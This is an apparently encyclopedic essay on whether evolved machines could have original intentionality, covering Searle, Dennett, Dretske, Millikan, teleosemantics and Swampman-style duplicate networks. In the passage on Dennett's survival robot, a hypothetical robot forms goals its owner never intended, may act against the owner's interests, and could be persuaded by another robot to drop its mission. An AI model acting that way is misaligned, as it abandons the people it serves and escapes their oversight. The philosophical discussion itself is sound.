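# Evolution as a Route to Genuine Intentionality and Goals in Machines

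## What it would mean for a machine to have goals of its own

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Philosophers have long asked whether a machine could have such states or could only behave as if it had them. Evolution may be one way to produce them in machines. Natural selection produced animals that perceive, remember and want things, and nobody designed them to do so. If the same sort of process can run on a computer, it might produce machines whose goals and thoughts are their own, rather than given to them by an engineer or copied from people.

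### Original and derived intentionality

In philosophy, a mental state is intentional if it is about something, whether or not it involves a purpose. Intending to catch a train is an intentional state, and so is believing that the train has left. The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, counts beliefs, desires and intentions as intentional but excludes undirected forms of anxiety and depression, since these are not about anything in particular.

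A state's content is what it represents, and a state with content can be wrong. The belief that today is sunny, for example, is false if today is not sunny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers think that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent.

The printed word "rain" is about rain only because English speakers use it that way. This kind of aboutness is called derived intentionality. Original intentionality is aboutness that does not depend on the purposes of a maker or user. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau (2016) explains why it seems necessary. The sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" has its meaning because speakers connect it with a certain thought. If that thought had its meaning only because another thought interpreted it, and so on, the explanation would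 never end, so something must have meaning without being interpreted. Daniel Dennett disagreed, holding that all intentionality is derived, including ours.

Goals raise a similar question of ownership. In one tradition, a system is goal-directed if it can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes, and stay on course when disturbed. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reviews that tradition and the arguments against it. A textbook example is the human body, which keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl is not supposed to qualify, because simple physical law explains its motion. Other philosophers have a stricter requirement, that the system have an inner representation of the end. Okasha also takes seriously the possibility that people project goals onto nature, and that talk of goals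 is at best a useful way of thinking.

A thermostat passes the looser test. It brings the room back to 20 degrees whether someone has opened a window or lit a stove. But the householder chose 20 degrees, and any stake the thermostat has in that temperature comes from the householder. To have a goal of its own, a machine would need one that did not come from anyone else's purposes in this way.

### Searle's Chinese room

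Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat it. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story, which Searle disputed in a 1980 paper.

Searle asked his readers to imagine him alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape alone. People outside pass in more symbols, and he passes back whatever the rules prescribe. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are questions about a story, and the ones he passes back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program would do, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running the program cannot be enough for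 understanding.

Searle distinguished between simulating a thing and producing it. A simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and a simulated fire doesn't burn anything down. He saw no reason to treat understanding differently. In his view, a program follows rules for handling shapes, and its symbols have meaning only to the people who write and use it, so all its intentionality is derived.

Searle believed that machines can think. He wrote that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. One with a different chemistry might also think. But he denied that running a program is enough to produce thought. He believed that putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs would not help, because the man in the Chinese room could receive symbols from the camera and send symbols to the motors without knowing that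 he was doing either.

A program produced by a million generations of selection is still a program, and a person with enough time could follow its instructions by hand. If Searle is right, the fact that it evolved makes no difference to whether it has genuine intentionality.

Searle's critics reply that a running computer is more than a set of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a parody by David Chalmers: recipes are purely formal, nothing purely formal suffices for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, and therefore following a recipe cannot be enough to make a cake. A written recipe is not crumbly, but following it involves flour and an oven. Similarly, running a program involves electrical states that cause other states and can connect with things outside the machine. The parody shows a gap in Searle's argument, though it leaves open which causal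 connections would make a state be about something.

### The charge of imitation

Another reason for doubt is that people judge whether others have thoughts largely from what they say and do, and this judgement is less reliable when a system says and does those things by imitating people.

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, begin with a toy that plays the word "hello" when a child switches it on. Among people, "hello" normally indicates an intention to greet. The toy makes the sound because its designers modelled it on people and expected a child to hear it as a greeting. This fully explains the sound without attributing any intention to the toy. They extend the point to language models, which learn in their initial training to match human text. Different texts would have led to different output,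 even if the world had been the same.

Their argument is about consciousness, but it also applies to intentionality, since an intention to greet is an intentional state. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, similarly contrasts language models with animals, because imitation offers a rival explanation of the models' behaviour but not of the animals'.

The argument removes a reason to believe in the inner state but does not show that the state is absent. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that a mimic may have the feature it mimics, and that later training which rewards correct answers or successful action makes a language model less of a pure mimic. Gilestro (2026), in *The Mimicry Trap How We Define Intelligence to Exclude Inconvenient Minds*, objects to a broader habit of acknowledging a performance and then refusing to count it as evidence. This objection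 is fair against anyone who would call every possible performance imitation, but it applies less to an argument based on a particular history of copying.

Here evolved machines have an advantage. An agent that evolved in a simulated world containing no people, and no records of people, had no human behaviour to copy. Evolution can produce mimics, but only where there is something to resemble and an audience that reacts to the resemblance, and most evolved traits have neither. The viceroy butterfly, for example, resembles the monarch and so puts off predators that have learned to avoid monarchs.

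### What a heart is for

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, agreed with Searle that adding machines do not really add; people use them to add. But he attributed this to the machines' history. On his account, natural selection and learning produce states with genuine content, and most machines have undergone neither. A machine might therefore come to have such states by acquiring the right history, a possibility that Searle's argument rules out.

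The heart illustrates why history should matter. It pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both effects are regular, and doctors can use the sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and the thump came along with the pumping. A trait's selected function is the effect for which selection kept its earlier instances. Karen Neander's 1991 definition requires that the effect contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and that it caused selection to favour the genes behind the trait.

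Something can have a function in this sense and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because natural selection favored earlier pineal glands for doing so. Such functions also don't need a designer. Hearts have the function of pumping blood even though nobody intended them to, unlike a computer's trackpad, which is for moving the cursor because somebody designed it for that.

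Some philosophers define a part's function by what it currently contributes to the working of the whole, regardless of its history. Defenders of selected functions reply that this definition doesn't adequately account for malfunction, because a part that stopped contributing would seem to have lost its function too.

A behaviour's goal can differ from the function it was selected for. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial lamps can reveal that the movement aims at a roughly constant level of light. But selection probably favoured the movement for something that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators.

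### How a state can be wrong

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function, usually one it has because of selection. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) compares representations to a cat's whiskers, which cats have because whiskers helped their ancestors find their way around.

Papineau's example is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. These monkeys have separate calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into the trees at the first, look up at the second and look down at the third. The eagle call means "eagle", on this view, because looking up is useful to a monkey when an eagle is overhead. The general recipe has four parts:

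- an inner state or signal, R (the call);
- the behaviour it prompts, B (looking up);
- the end that this behaviour has the biological purpose of achieving, E (survival);
- the condition under which B will bring about E, which is C (an eagle overhead).

R represents C. The sender and receiver can also be parts of one animal, as when a monkey's visual system produces a brain state and its motor system responds to it.

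If a state's function determines what it represents, the state can misrepresent. A simpler theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, rules out error. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On the simpler theory, the state in her head represents "cat or small fox", so she has made no mistake. On the functional theory, a vervet that gives the eagle call at a passing cloud has given a false alarm, because looking up benefited vervets by helping them escape eagles, not clouds. Papineau points out that the call would keep its meaning even if a large majority of alarms were false. Selection may favour monkeys that call too readily, because a needless glance does little harm and missing an eagle can be fatal.

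The theory covers desires as well as beliefs. Papineau treats a desire for water as a mechanism whose specific function is to get water into the body. The desire has fulfilled that function even if a failing stomach means the water does no good. A system's own goals would then be the results its motivational states were selected to bring about.

Working out exactly what a signal represents is harder. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. If a bar magnet is held above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have either misrepresented where the mud is or correctly indicated the local magnetic field, and Dretske saw that the history of selection seems to fit both descriptions. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, determines what a signal represents by what the system using it needs in order to succeed. On her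 theory, a frog's visual signal is about frog food, because food nourishes the frog and light on the retina does not.

### Running selection on a machine

According to these ideas, selection gave organisms original intentionality without a designer. Selection can also run on machines, so machines could acquire it in the same way.

Artificial evolution makes the claim about machines worth testing. A researcher starts with a population of individuals, each with slightly different settings. A scoring rule, called the fitness function, determines which individuals reproduce. Their offspring are copies with small random changes, called mutations, and make up the next generation.

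Suppose four simulated creatures live on a line, with food at the bright end. Each has a single setting that fixes how fast it moves towards the light, and a negative number sends it away. The settings start at −0.6, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the fitness function counts the pieces of food each creature reaches in a fixed time. The computer deletes the two lowest scorers and copies each of the others twice, with mutations, which might give 0.1, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.55. Then it scores the new four. After enough rounds, the creatures will tend to move quickly towards the light, although nobody wrote an instruction to do so. As in nature, the mutations occur regardless of whether they help. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that training a language model is different, because it adjusts the model's settings in the direction of lower error.

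On a teleosemantic reading, the creature's light sensor has acquired a function, and perhaps the content "food this way." If a lamp is placed at the other end of the line, where there is no food, the creature will approach it. This is a mistake if the content is "food this way," but correct if "light this way" is the better description. Teleosemantics faces the same puzzle here as it does with the bacteria.

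Philosophers dispute the premise about organisms for several reasons. Many trace original intentionality to consciousness and consider a history of selection irrelevant. Others reject teleosemantics because it implies that an exact duplicate of a person, formed by chance and so without a history, would have no thoughts. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more narrowly that selection may determine what a state means once an organism already uses its states in an organised way, but that using this to explain how representation first arose assumes what needs to be explained.

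Few would deny that a computer can run an evolutionary loop. The dispute is over whether this is the right kind of selection, because a person chose the fitness function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on teleological theories says that functions that ground original intentionality cannot themselves depend on other intentional phenomena, or the account becomes circular. An experimenter's wish for creatures that find food is an intentional phenomenon. Greyhound breeding is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Breeders choose which greyhounds reproduce, and the intentionality of a greyhound's sight of a hare still doesn't derive from the breeder, but natural selection had built the eyes of dogs long before anyone kept them. A better test would be an experiment in which nobody sets a fitness function.

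Searle's distinction between a simulation and the real thing still applies. In the example, the computer really does copy some settings and delete others because of their effects. But the food is only simulated, so if the sensor's state is about anything, it is about something inside the computer.

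## A robot built to protect its sleeping owner

A person chooses the fitness function in an artificial evolution experiment, which seems to make the evolved creature's goals second-hand. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that all goals, including human ones, are second-hand. He argued for this in "Evolution, Error and Intentionality", a chapter of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, using the examples of a coin detector and a robot.

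The argument grew out of a 1985 conversation in which Dennett suggested to the philosopher Jerry Fodor that they begin with a simple case of misrepresentation, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right about artefacts and a vending machine has only derived intentionality. Until then Dennett had assumed that Fodor was on his side.

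### A coin detector moves to Panama

An American soft-drink machine contains a device that tests coins. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. We would naturally say that Q means "a US quarter is here", and that the device makes a mistake when some other disc of the right size, weight and material puts it into Q.

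This counts as a mistake only because the people who built and own the machine want quarters. Physically, the disc has the properties the device tests for, and the parts work as they always do.

Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as the US quarter, and standard vending machines cannot tell the US coin from a quarter-balboa minted between 1966 and 1984, though a person can by looking at the designs. In Panama the owner wants quarter-balboas, so Q now means "a quarter-balboa is here", even though nothing inside the device has changed. A US quarter that triggers Q now counts as the counterfeit.

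Dennett, following Ruth Millikan, argues that when the meaning changes depends on why the device is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, then the first quarter-balboa it accepts is a correct detection. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though it may soon acquire a meaning if someone notices that the device is useful and puts it to work.

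Critics pointed out that a vending machine is a poor example of a thinker. Dennett explained in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993) that he chose it for that reason. Everyone agrees about what to say of a coin detector, so anyone who thinks minds work differently has to show which feature of a mind involves a different principle.

Many philosophers think that minds work differently from the coin detector. Dennett imagines a man called Jones who unknowingly travels to a planet that has "schmorses" instead of horses, which look the same but are a different kind of animal. Jones sees a schmorse. Fodor, Searle and Dretske would say there must be a fact about whether he wrongly believes it is a horse or rightly believes it is a schmorse, even if nobody can discover which. Dennett thought that Jones's case is like the coin detector's, and that there may be no such fact.

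### Four hundred years of guard duty

Dennett uses the robot to make the idea that minds are special less compelling. He imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and can live that long only by lying in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over 400 years, and the sleeper cannot count on distant descendants to provide them. One plan is to install the capsule at a well-supplied site, but then it cannot move if someone decides to build a road there. The other is to put it inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for new sources of energy. Dennett compares the first plan to a plant and the second to an animal, and he chooses the second.

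Since its owner will be unconscious, the robot has to steer itself. It must recognise fuel and danger, and make new plans as conditions change. Other people may have built similar robots, so it may have to compete with them for energy, fresh water and lubricants, and work out when an alliance would help. Its designer will economise where possible and give it only the powers of discrimination it is likely to need.

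Such a robot will have goals that its owner never thought of. Keeping the sleeper alive might lead it into projects that last a century, and some of these will be ill-advised. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for a different one. To do all this, it will almost certainly need to monitor its own internal states, and it will be able to report what it takes them to mean.

According to Searle and Fodor, the robot still has no original intentionality. In their view, it exists to protect its owner and only appears to plan and decide. Dennett asks what else someone must accept if they accept this view, rather than attacking it directly.

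### The same verdict for people

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes cannot see or move. They influence how bodies develop, and genes that contributed to successful bodies left more copies. Dennett's robot story has the same shape, with a sleeping owner in place of the genes. The argument goes as follows:

1. The robot has only derived intentionality, because a design process built it to serve the interests of something else.
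2. Natural selection is also a design process, and it shaped human beings as machines for preserving genes.
3. People can pursue ends that do nothing for their genes, but this doesn't set them apart, because the robot can also act against its owner's interests.
4. Therefore, if the robot has only derived intentionality, so do people.

One could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first step and allowing that a sophisticated artefact may have whatever intentionality people have. Whether one avoids the conclusion this way or accepts it, people and robots end up with the same kind of intentionality. Dennett accepts both the first step and the conclusion, though he still calls human intentionality real. He holds that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper, because each list's meaning depends on its role in a larger scheme of purposes.

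In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett wrote that he had been dumbfounded to see philosophers dismiss the second step as too radical, because the biology behind it is uncontroversial. He was right about the biology, and his more careful critics accept it, but they question whether being a product of selection is enough like being a product of engineering.

On Dennett's view, evolution cannot give a machine meanings that aren't derived from something else, because no creature has ever had such meanings. This is unwelcome to anyone drawn to evolution as a way to make a machine with thoughts of its own. An engineered robot, an agent that evolved in a simulation and a human being all have the same kind of intentionality on this view. The evolved agent's goals come from a fitness function, the fitness function comes from an experimenter, and the experimenter's purposes come from natural selection, but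 the number of steps doesn't change the kind of intentionality the agent has.

According to Papineau's regress argument, something must have meaning without needing interpretation. Dennett ends the regress at natural selection. He says that if anything deserves to be called original, in the thin sense of not deriving from anything earlier, it is the purposes of selection. But selection, which he treats as the source of meaning, has no thoughts and represents nothing. Hearts spread for a reason, but nobody had that reason in mind.

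Dennett also denied that this blind process differs sharply from an intelligent engineer. Some engineers work by habit and adopt a good design if it happens to occur to them. A perfect intentional system would always respond to the meaning of its situation on principle, rather than getting things right by chance. His 1993 paper compares this ideal to a frictionless bearing and says that no system, human or otherwise, lives up to it.

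This theory conflicts with the feeling that people know what they mean. If the same state can mean one thing in the United States and another in Panama, without any internal change, then thinkers have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean. Dennett accepted this conclusion and believed that much of the resistance to his view came from reluctance to accept it.

The makers of a machine have no special authority over its function either. Dennett describes someone who tries to make a pocket watch but produces a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. The maker's intention is a fact about the object's past, but Dennett thought that what an object does well is usually a better guide to its function. If he is right, an experimenter who selects agents for finding food can't settle what their internal states mean by pointing to the fitness function.

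### Whether genes have any meaning to pass on

A printed word gets its meaning from people who can already think. Genes can't think about anything, so it is hard to see what meaning they could pass on. Dennett himself admitted that it seemed embarrassing to derive real intentionality from something that has it only metaphorically.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa attacked the argument in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006). They found four claims in Dennett's writing: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that there is no such thing as original intentionality. The second and third do not fit together well, since calling intentionality "only derived" means little without another kind to contrast it with. Adams and Aizawa argue that Dennett establishes none of the four for the contents of thoughts.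 In their view, street signs and sentences get their content from thoughts, whose own content does not come from anything else that has content. They allow that people may be born with some representations, but argue that these are not representations for the genes, because genes do not use them.

Dennett also relied on a logical similarity between selection and thought. Swapping two names for the same thing normally leaves a true sentence true, but it can make a true report of belief false. In an example from Allen's *Intentionality* (2001), John may believe that Margaret Thatcher was deposed without believing that the first female British prime minister was deposed, because he may not know they are the same person. Similarly, it is true that selection favoured hearts for pumping but false that it favoured them for thumping, although the same hearts did both. Philosophers call this feature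 of statements intensionality, with an "s". Dennett saw it as a sign that selection is sensitive to reasons, even though it represents none.

Fodor disagreed in *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin* (1996), arguing that the intentionality of minds is quite different from the intensionality of selection and not reducible to it. An example from Allen supports Fodor's case. Nine is necessarily greater than seven, but even if there are nine planets, the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven, since there could have been fewer. Here too, swapping terms that refer to the same thing can make a true statement false, yet this doesn't mean that arithmetic has a mind. So the logical similarity between minds and selection doesn't show that selection has anything like purposes to pass on.

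Dennett answered in *Granny versus mother nature* that Fodor had missed the chief beauty of Darwin's idea. The idea explains how living things could come gradually from non-living things, and it can explain in the same way how meaning came from things without meaning.

This is a good reply to the question of where meaning came from, but it does not answer Adams and Aizawa. If meaning arose in small steps from something that had none, then thoughts did not receive it from anything that already had it, which is what most people meant by "original". Supporters of teleosemantics give much the same account of selection as Dennett, and many of them call the result original intentionality, so this part of the disagreement is about a word. More seriously, the two sides also disagree about whether selection gives each state one definite meaning.

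Adams and Aizawa's defence removes one reason for thinking that nothing could have underived content. It leaves open which natural conditions produce such content, and therefore whether evolved machines can have it. An evolved agent would have underived content if it met those conditions.

Fodor later went further and argued, according to Harnad in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, that only minds can select, and that Darwin's comparison of nature with animal breeders was therefore misleading. If he was right, talk of what a trait was selected for would be literally true in artificial evolution, where an experimenter does the selecting, and only a metaphor in the wild. But the purpose would belong to the experimenter, and any meaning based on it would be derived.

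### What a programmer explains and selection does not

Bence Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, objects to the comparison between selection and design on different grounds. He points out that an outside cause is not enough to make something derived. His shirt was white partly because he had avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. A computer's intentionality is derived because the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer is for. Dennett therefore needs selection to be enough to explain what the human mind is for.

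For a corkscrew the explanation is simple. Someone designed it to open bottles, so opening bottles is its function. For a heart there is an extra step. Selection acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, and this gives the person's own heart a function only if it is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to decide what belongs to the type:

- By function. Hearts are the things whose function is to pump blood. But function is what the account was supposed to explain, so this is circular.
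- By form. Fish, frogs and birds have hearts of different shapes, and a deformed heart is still a heart.
- By descent. An eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, but a wing is not a foreleg. One could count only recent ancestors, but how far back "recent" goes depends on when selection began to favour a different use, and that brings function in again.

He concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense that ours is not. He adds that this does not show that computers cannot think.

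An older dispute concerns whether selection can explain an individual's traits at all. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, argued that it can't, because selection only removes individuals. On his view, a cat has sharp teeth because of mutation and inheritance, and the death of its blunt-toothed uncle did not affect them. Karen Neander replied that selection does help to explain such traits when changes accumulate over many rounds of selection. Dennett may not need to win this dispute. Nanay notes that it would be enough for him if selection explained why intentionality is common in the human population.

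An evolved controller seems to fall on the human side of Nanay's distinction. The experimenter wrote the scoring rule but did not design the controller's parts, so the experimenter's intentions cannot fully explain what each part is for. But supporters of teleosemantics have reason to hesitate before accepting Nanay's argument. If selection cannot give a heart its function without circularity, it cannot give a brain state its function either, and their account of content fails along with Dennett's.

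### Dretske's appeal to learning

Dretske agreed that the survival robot would have no thoughts of its own when it left the factory. He told Dennett that an artefact could not have original intentionality at the moment of its creation but could, at least in principle, acquire it later. The engineers assign functions to the robot's parts, and assigned functions yield only derived content. If the robot then learns from its surroundings, some of its states may come to have functions that nobody assigned.

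Dretske turned to learning because of the magnetic bacteria, whose history of selection fits two readings of their inner state, "mud this way" and "magnetic north this way". Giving them a second sensor would not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if they could also use dim light, one could describe their inner state as a detector of "magnetic north or dim light". In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature has states with definite content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing.

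Suppose the robot first learns to find fuel by its smell, then by the shape of storage tanks, and later by the noise of pumps. No fixed list of cues specifies what its inner state has the function of detecting, because the robot can always learn another. Fuel is what the cues have in common, so the state is about fuel.

Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line marking the end of learning, because the robot's state cannot be wrong until it has finished acquiring a meaning. He saw no principled way to tell whether a robot that approaches a water tank on its fortieth day is making a mistake or is still in the training that fixes what the state means.

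Dennett pointed out that Dretske's account gives no meaning to states that an animal is born with. Dretske accepted this and said that there are no innate beliefs. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, although it has had no chance to learn why this is useful. Dretske treated whether a reason belongs to the animal as a yes-or-no question, while Dennett thought it a matter of degree, with the cuckoo near one end and a calculating human murderer near the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that innate senses seem able to misrepresent, and that by 1988 Dretske appeared to have given up learning as a general requirement. He still required it for content that explains behaviour.

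Dennett also replied that if trial and error in one lifetime can give a state a natural function, then trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same for a species. He did not think either process produces a single, definite meaning.

If Dretske's 1986 view is right, evolution alone is not enough to give an agent original intentionality. An agent with connections fixed from birth would be like the cuckoo, however many generations it took to evolve. An evolved agent that learned could acquire original intentionality, but so could an engineered robot that learned in the same way. Evolution would matter mainly for producing good learners.

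### The frog and the lead pellet

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are often flies. If someone tosses a lead pellet past a frog, the frog may swallow it. The signal from the frog's eye is then false if it means "fly", but true if it means "small, dark, moving thing", in which case any error occurs later in the brain. If we keep broadening the content until it covers everything that triggers the signal, the signal can never be false.

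A full history of selection may not settle what a detector represents. Fodor imagined a place where flies are the only small, dark, moving things. Each snap that fed one of the frog's ancestors there caught something that was both a fly and a small, dark, moving thing. We can describe the frog's detector as selected for catching either, so Fodor concluded that selection leaves the content undecided. Even where the two don't always go together, another difficulty remains, because selection favoured the detector for a whole chain of effects. It responded to dark moving things, and this helped frogs to catch them, feed and reproduce.

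Dennett agreed that the content is indeterminate, but he did not see this as an objection. He held that when the evidence supports several interpretations of what something is for, no deeper fact makes one of them right. But he did not conclude that the most cautious interpretation is best. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve circuits that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg noticed that before there were buildings, almost nothing looked like this except another animal seen from the front. So the circuit signals roughly "someone is looking at you", and calling it a symmetry detector leaves out what it is for. But Dennett thought there was no exact answer to whether it means "predator" or "predator, mate or rival".

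Other philosophers have tried to find a single answer for the frog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts. Neander argues that the frog's eye has never been sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nutritional value. Millikan's answer is frog food. Manolo Martínez chooses the natural kind that explains why the relevant properties occur together, and Nicholas Agar includes all the properties that contributed to selection. These answers have different consequences for a lead pellet and for an edible beetle that is small, dark and moving:

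| What the signal means | Proponent | Lead pellet | Edible beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something small, dark and moving | Neander | Correct | Correct |
| Frog food | Millikan | Mistaken | Correct |
| A fly | Martínez | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Small, dark, moving frog food | Agar | Mistaken | Correct |

On Neander's account, a frog can still be wrong. If its thalamus, a part of the brain, is damaged, it may attack an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark.

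In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Marc Artiga separates two sources of the trouble. One is the chain of causes that leads to the signal, which includes the insect and the pattern of light on the retina. He thinks Millikan's approach deals with this, because a pattern of light doesn't nourish the animal. The other is that a single insect has many properties. It is small, nutritious and free of poison, and each of these helps explain why catching it was useful. Artiga doubts that Millikan's approach can choose among them. He also thinks pellets raise a separate problem. If an animal's ancestors never met a pellet, there is no more reason to take "fly or pellet" as the content than "fly or flying pig", and how to exclude such artificial categories is a puzzle for philosophy in general.

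In *Darwin and Disjunction*, Lawrence Shapiro denies that Fodor's descriptions are interchangeable. He argues that a state counts as solving a survival problem only under some descriptions, and that biologists who study foraging depend on choosing the right ones. A hungry frog needs to get food, and describing the frog's detector only in terms of dark dots leaves out why the detector helped.

Millikan (2021) also replies to Dennett directly, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*. She accepts that what selection favoured a trait for is often somewhat vague, but she thinks the vagueness is local and that most of what selection has favoured is definite within fairly narrow limits. She also warns against confusing gaps in the evidence with gaps in the facts. For example, nobody can find out everything that ancestral frogs ate, but there is still a definite fact about what each of them ate.

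A computer can record everything that every ancestor of an evolved machine met and ate, so the evidence need not have gaps. The experimenter can also add inedible decoys, so that catching something dark and moving no longer always gets the agent fed. If later agents evolve to ignore the decoys, "anything dark and moving" becomes a poor description of what their signal means. This would not reveal what the signal meant in agents that lived before the decoys, but nobody could blame the remaining uncertainty on missing evidence. Either one of the rival theories picks out the right content or, as Dennett believed, there is no further fact to find.

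## An exact duplicate that has no history

If a history of selection gives states their meaning, one of two physically identical beings could have thoughts while the other has none. The American philosopher Donald Davidson described such a pair in a lecture in Los Angeles in March 1986, in a passage that Language Log's *Retraction Watch* reprints. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and reduces Davidson, who is standing nearby, to his elements. By coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him, made of different molecules. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and returns their greetings in English. It moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles.

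Nobody can tell Swampman and Davidson apart, but Davidson thought they differed. Swampman cannot recognise a friend, because he has never met one. When he makes the sound "house", he does not mean house, because he never learned the word. Davidson concluded that Swampman had no thoughts.

Davidson's reason was that Swampman had never learned anything. Teleosemantics adds another reason, his lack of ancestors. His heart pumps blood, but it has no selected function because he has no ancestors whose hearts pumped blood. His brain states have no functions either, so on the standard theory they have no content.

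Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no genuine intentional states, partly because of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers think a person's experience depends only on their physical state at the time. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red. It then presumably seems to him that something is red, which is already a state about something. Supporters of teleosemantics must either deny that Swampman is conscious or hold that he could be conscious without any genuine intentional states.

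### Two identical networks

For a machine version of the case, suppose a neural network steers a small robot. The network is a list of numbers, called weights, that determine how sensor signals become wheel commands. It evolved over 5,000 generations, in which a computer kept the networks whose robots reached a charger and copied them with mutations. In another laboratory, a memory fault happens to leave exactly the same numbers on a disk, and someone loads them into an identical robot.

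The two robots do the same things when given the same inputs. According to standard teleosemantics, a signal in the evolved network may mean "charger ahead", and it is false if the robot is facing a lamp. The same signal in the accidental network means nothing, at least when the robot is first switched on, so it cannot be false.

A network with 100 eight-bit weights has about 10^241 possible settings, so nobody will ever see a random network duplicate an evolved one by chance. But a network with only four such weights has about 4.3 billion possible settings, and an ordinary computer can try that many at random, so tiny swamp networks could exist.

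An engineer might also work out the right numbers and type them in, which would give the network a history of a kind. Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), discusses a silicon implant that restores a patient's lost ability to form certain beliefs. If a technician designed the implant, it has a selectional history of a sort, through the technician's beliefs and desires. An identical implant that formed overnight by fluke would have none. The handwritten network is like the designed implant, and its functions seem to be derived because they come from its maker's purposes.

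### Accepting that the duplicate has no thoughts

Ruth Millikan described an accidental double in 1984, before Davidson's lecture, and denied that it would have beliefs or hopes. She defends that verdict in *On Swampkinds* (1996), concluding that Swampman "thinks not at all". If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, she writes, then making soup is as much its function as thinking. No way of using such a brain is correct or incorrect, so nothing in it is true or false.

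Millikan argues that the dispute over Swampman is about more than the word "thinking", because a science needs a group of things that resemble one another for a reason. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, since frogs inherit their genes from a common stock and selection removes many harmful changes. Swampman resembles Davidson because they have the same inner structure, but no such history connects him to human beings in general. In her view, the science of human psychology therefore does not cover him.

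That distinction would matter little to Swampman's doctor, who could treat him successfully with ordinary human medicine, or to the robot's engineer, who could use any test of the evolved network to predict what the accidental one will do. The missing history affects only whether the robot can be mistaken.

Millikan also argues against those who think Swampman's present abilities settle what his thoughts are about. Suppose his thought "my wife" is about Davidson's wife because he would respond to her in the right way. He would also respond that way to a perfect lookalike, and he would fail to respond that way to her in a good disguise. To get the right answer, one has to choose which imaginary situations count. Counting only what actually happens does not help, because he may mistake her sister for her and never find out. Appealing to what he would do in normal conditions does not help either,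 because what is normal for a person's perception depends on how that person learned to perceive, and Swampman has learned nothing.

Swampman may not lack thoughts for long. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman has no settled content, but holds that he gains it by interacting with the world, as feedback makes some of his ways of responding stable. The accidental robot might do the same if its network can learn. If its weights never change, it has less chance of acquiring content, although Shea also allows that a system can have functions because of how it has helped itself survive in the past.

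### Imaginary cases and actual kinds

In a 2001 paper, Papineau instead argues that Swampman is irrelevant because he does not exist. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, and imagining a world where some other liquid fills the rivers and quenches thirst does not refute them. Similarly, teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs turn out to be in the actual world.

Papineau had argued that a good theory could overrule people's intuitions about Swampman. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, changed his mind by asking whether it would be all right to kill and eat swamp people. Papineau agreed that it would be wrong. He came to think that people care whether something has states that play the part of beliefs and desires in its life, and that this concern would extend to swamp people even though selection had not produced those states.

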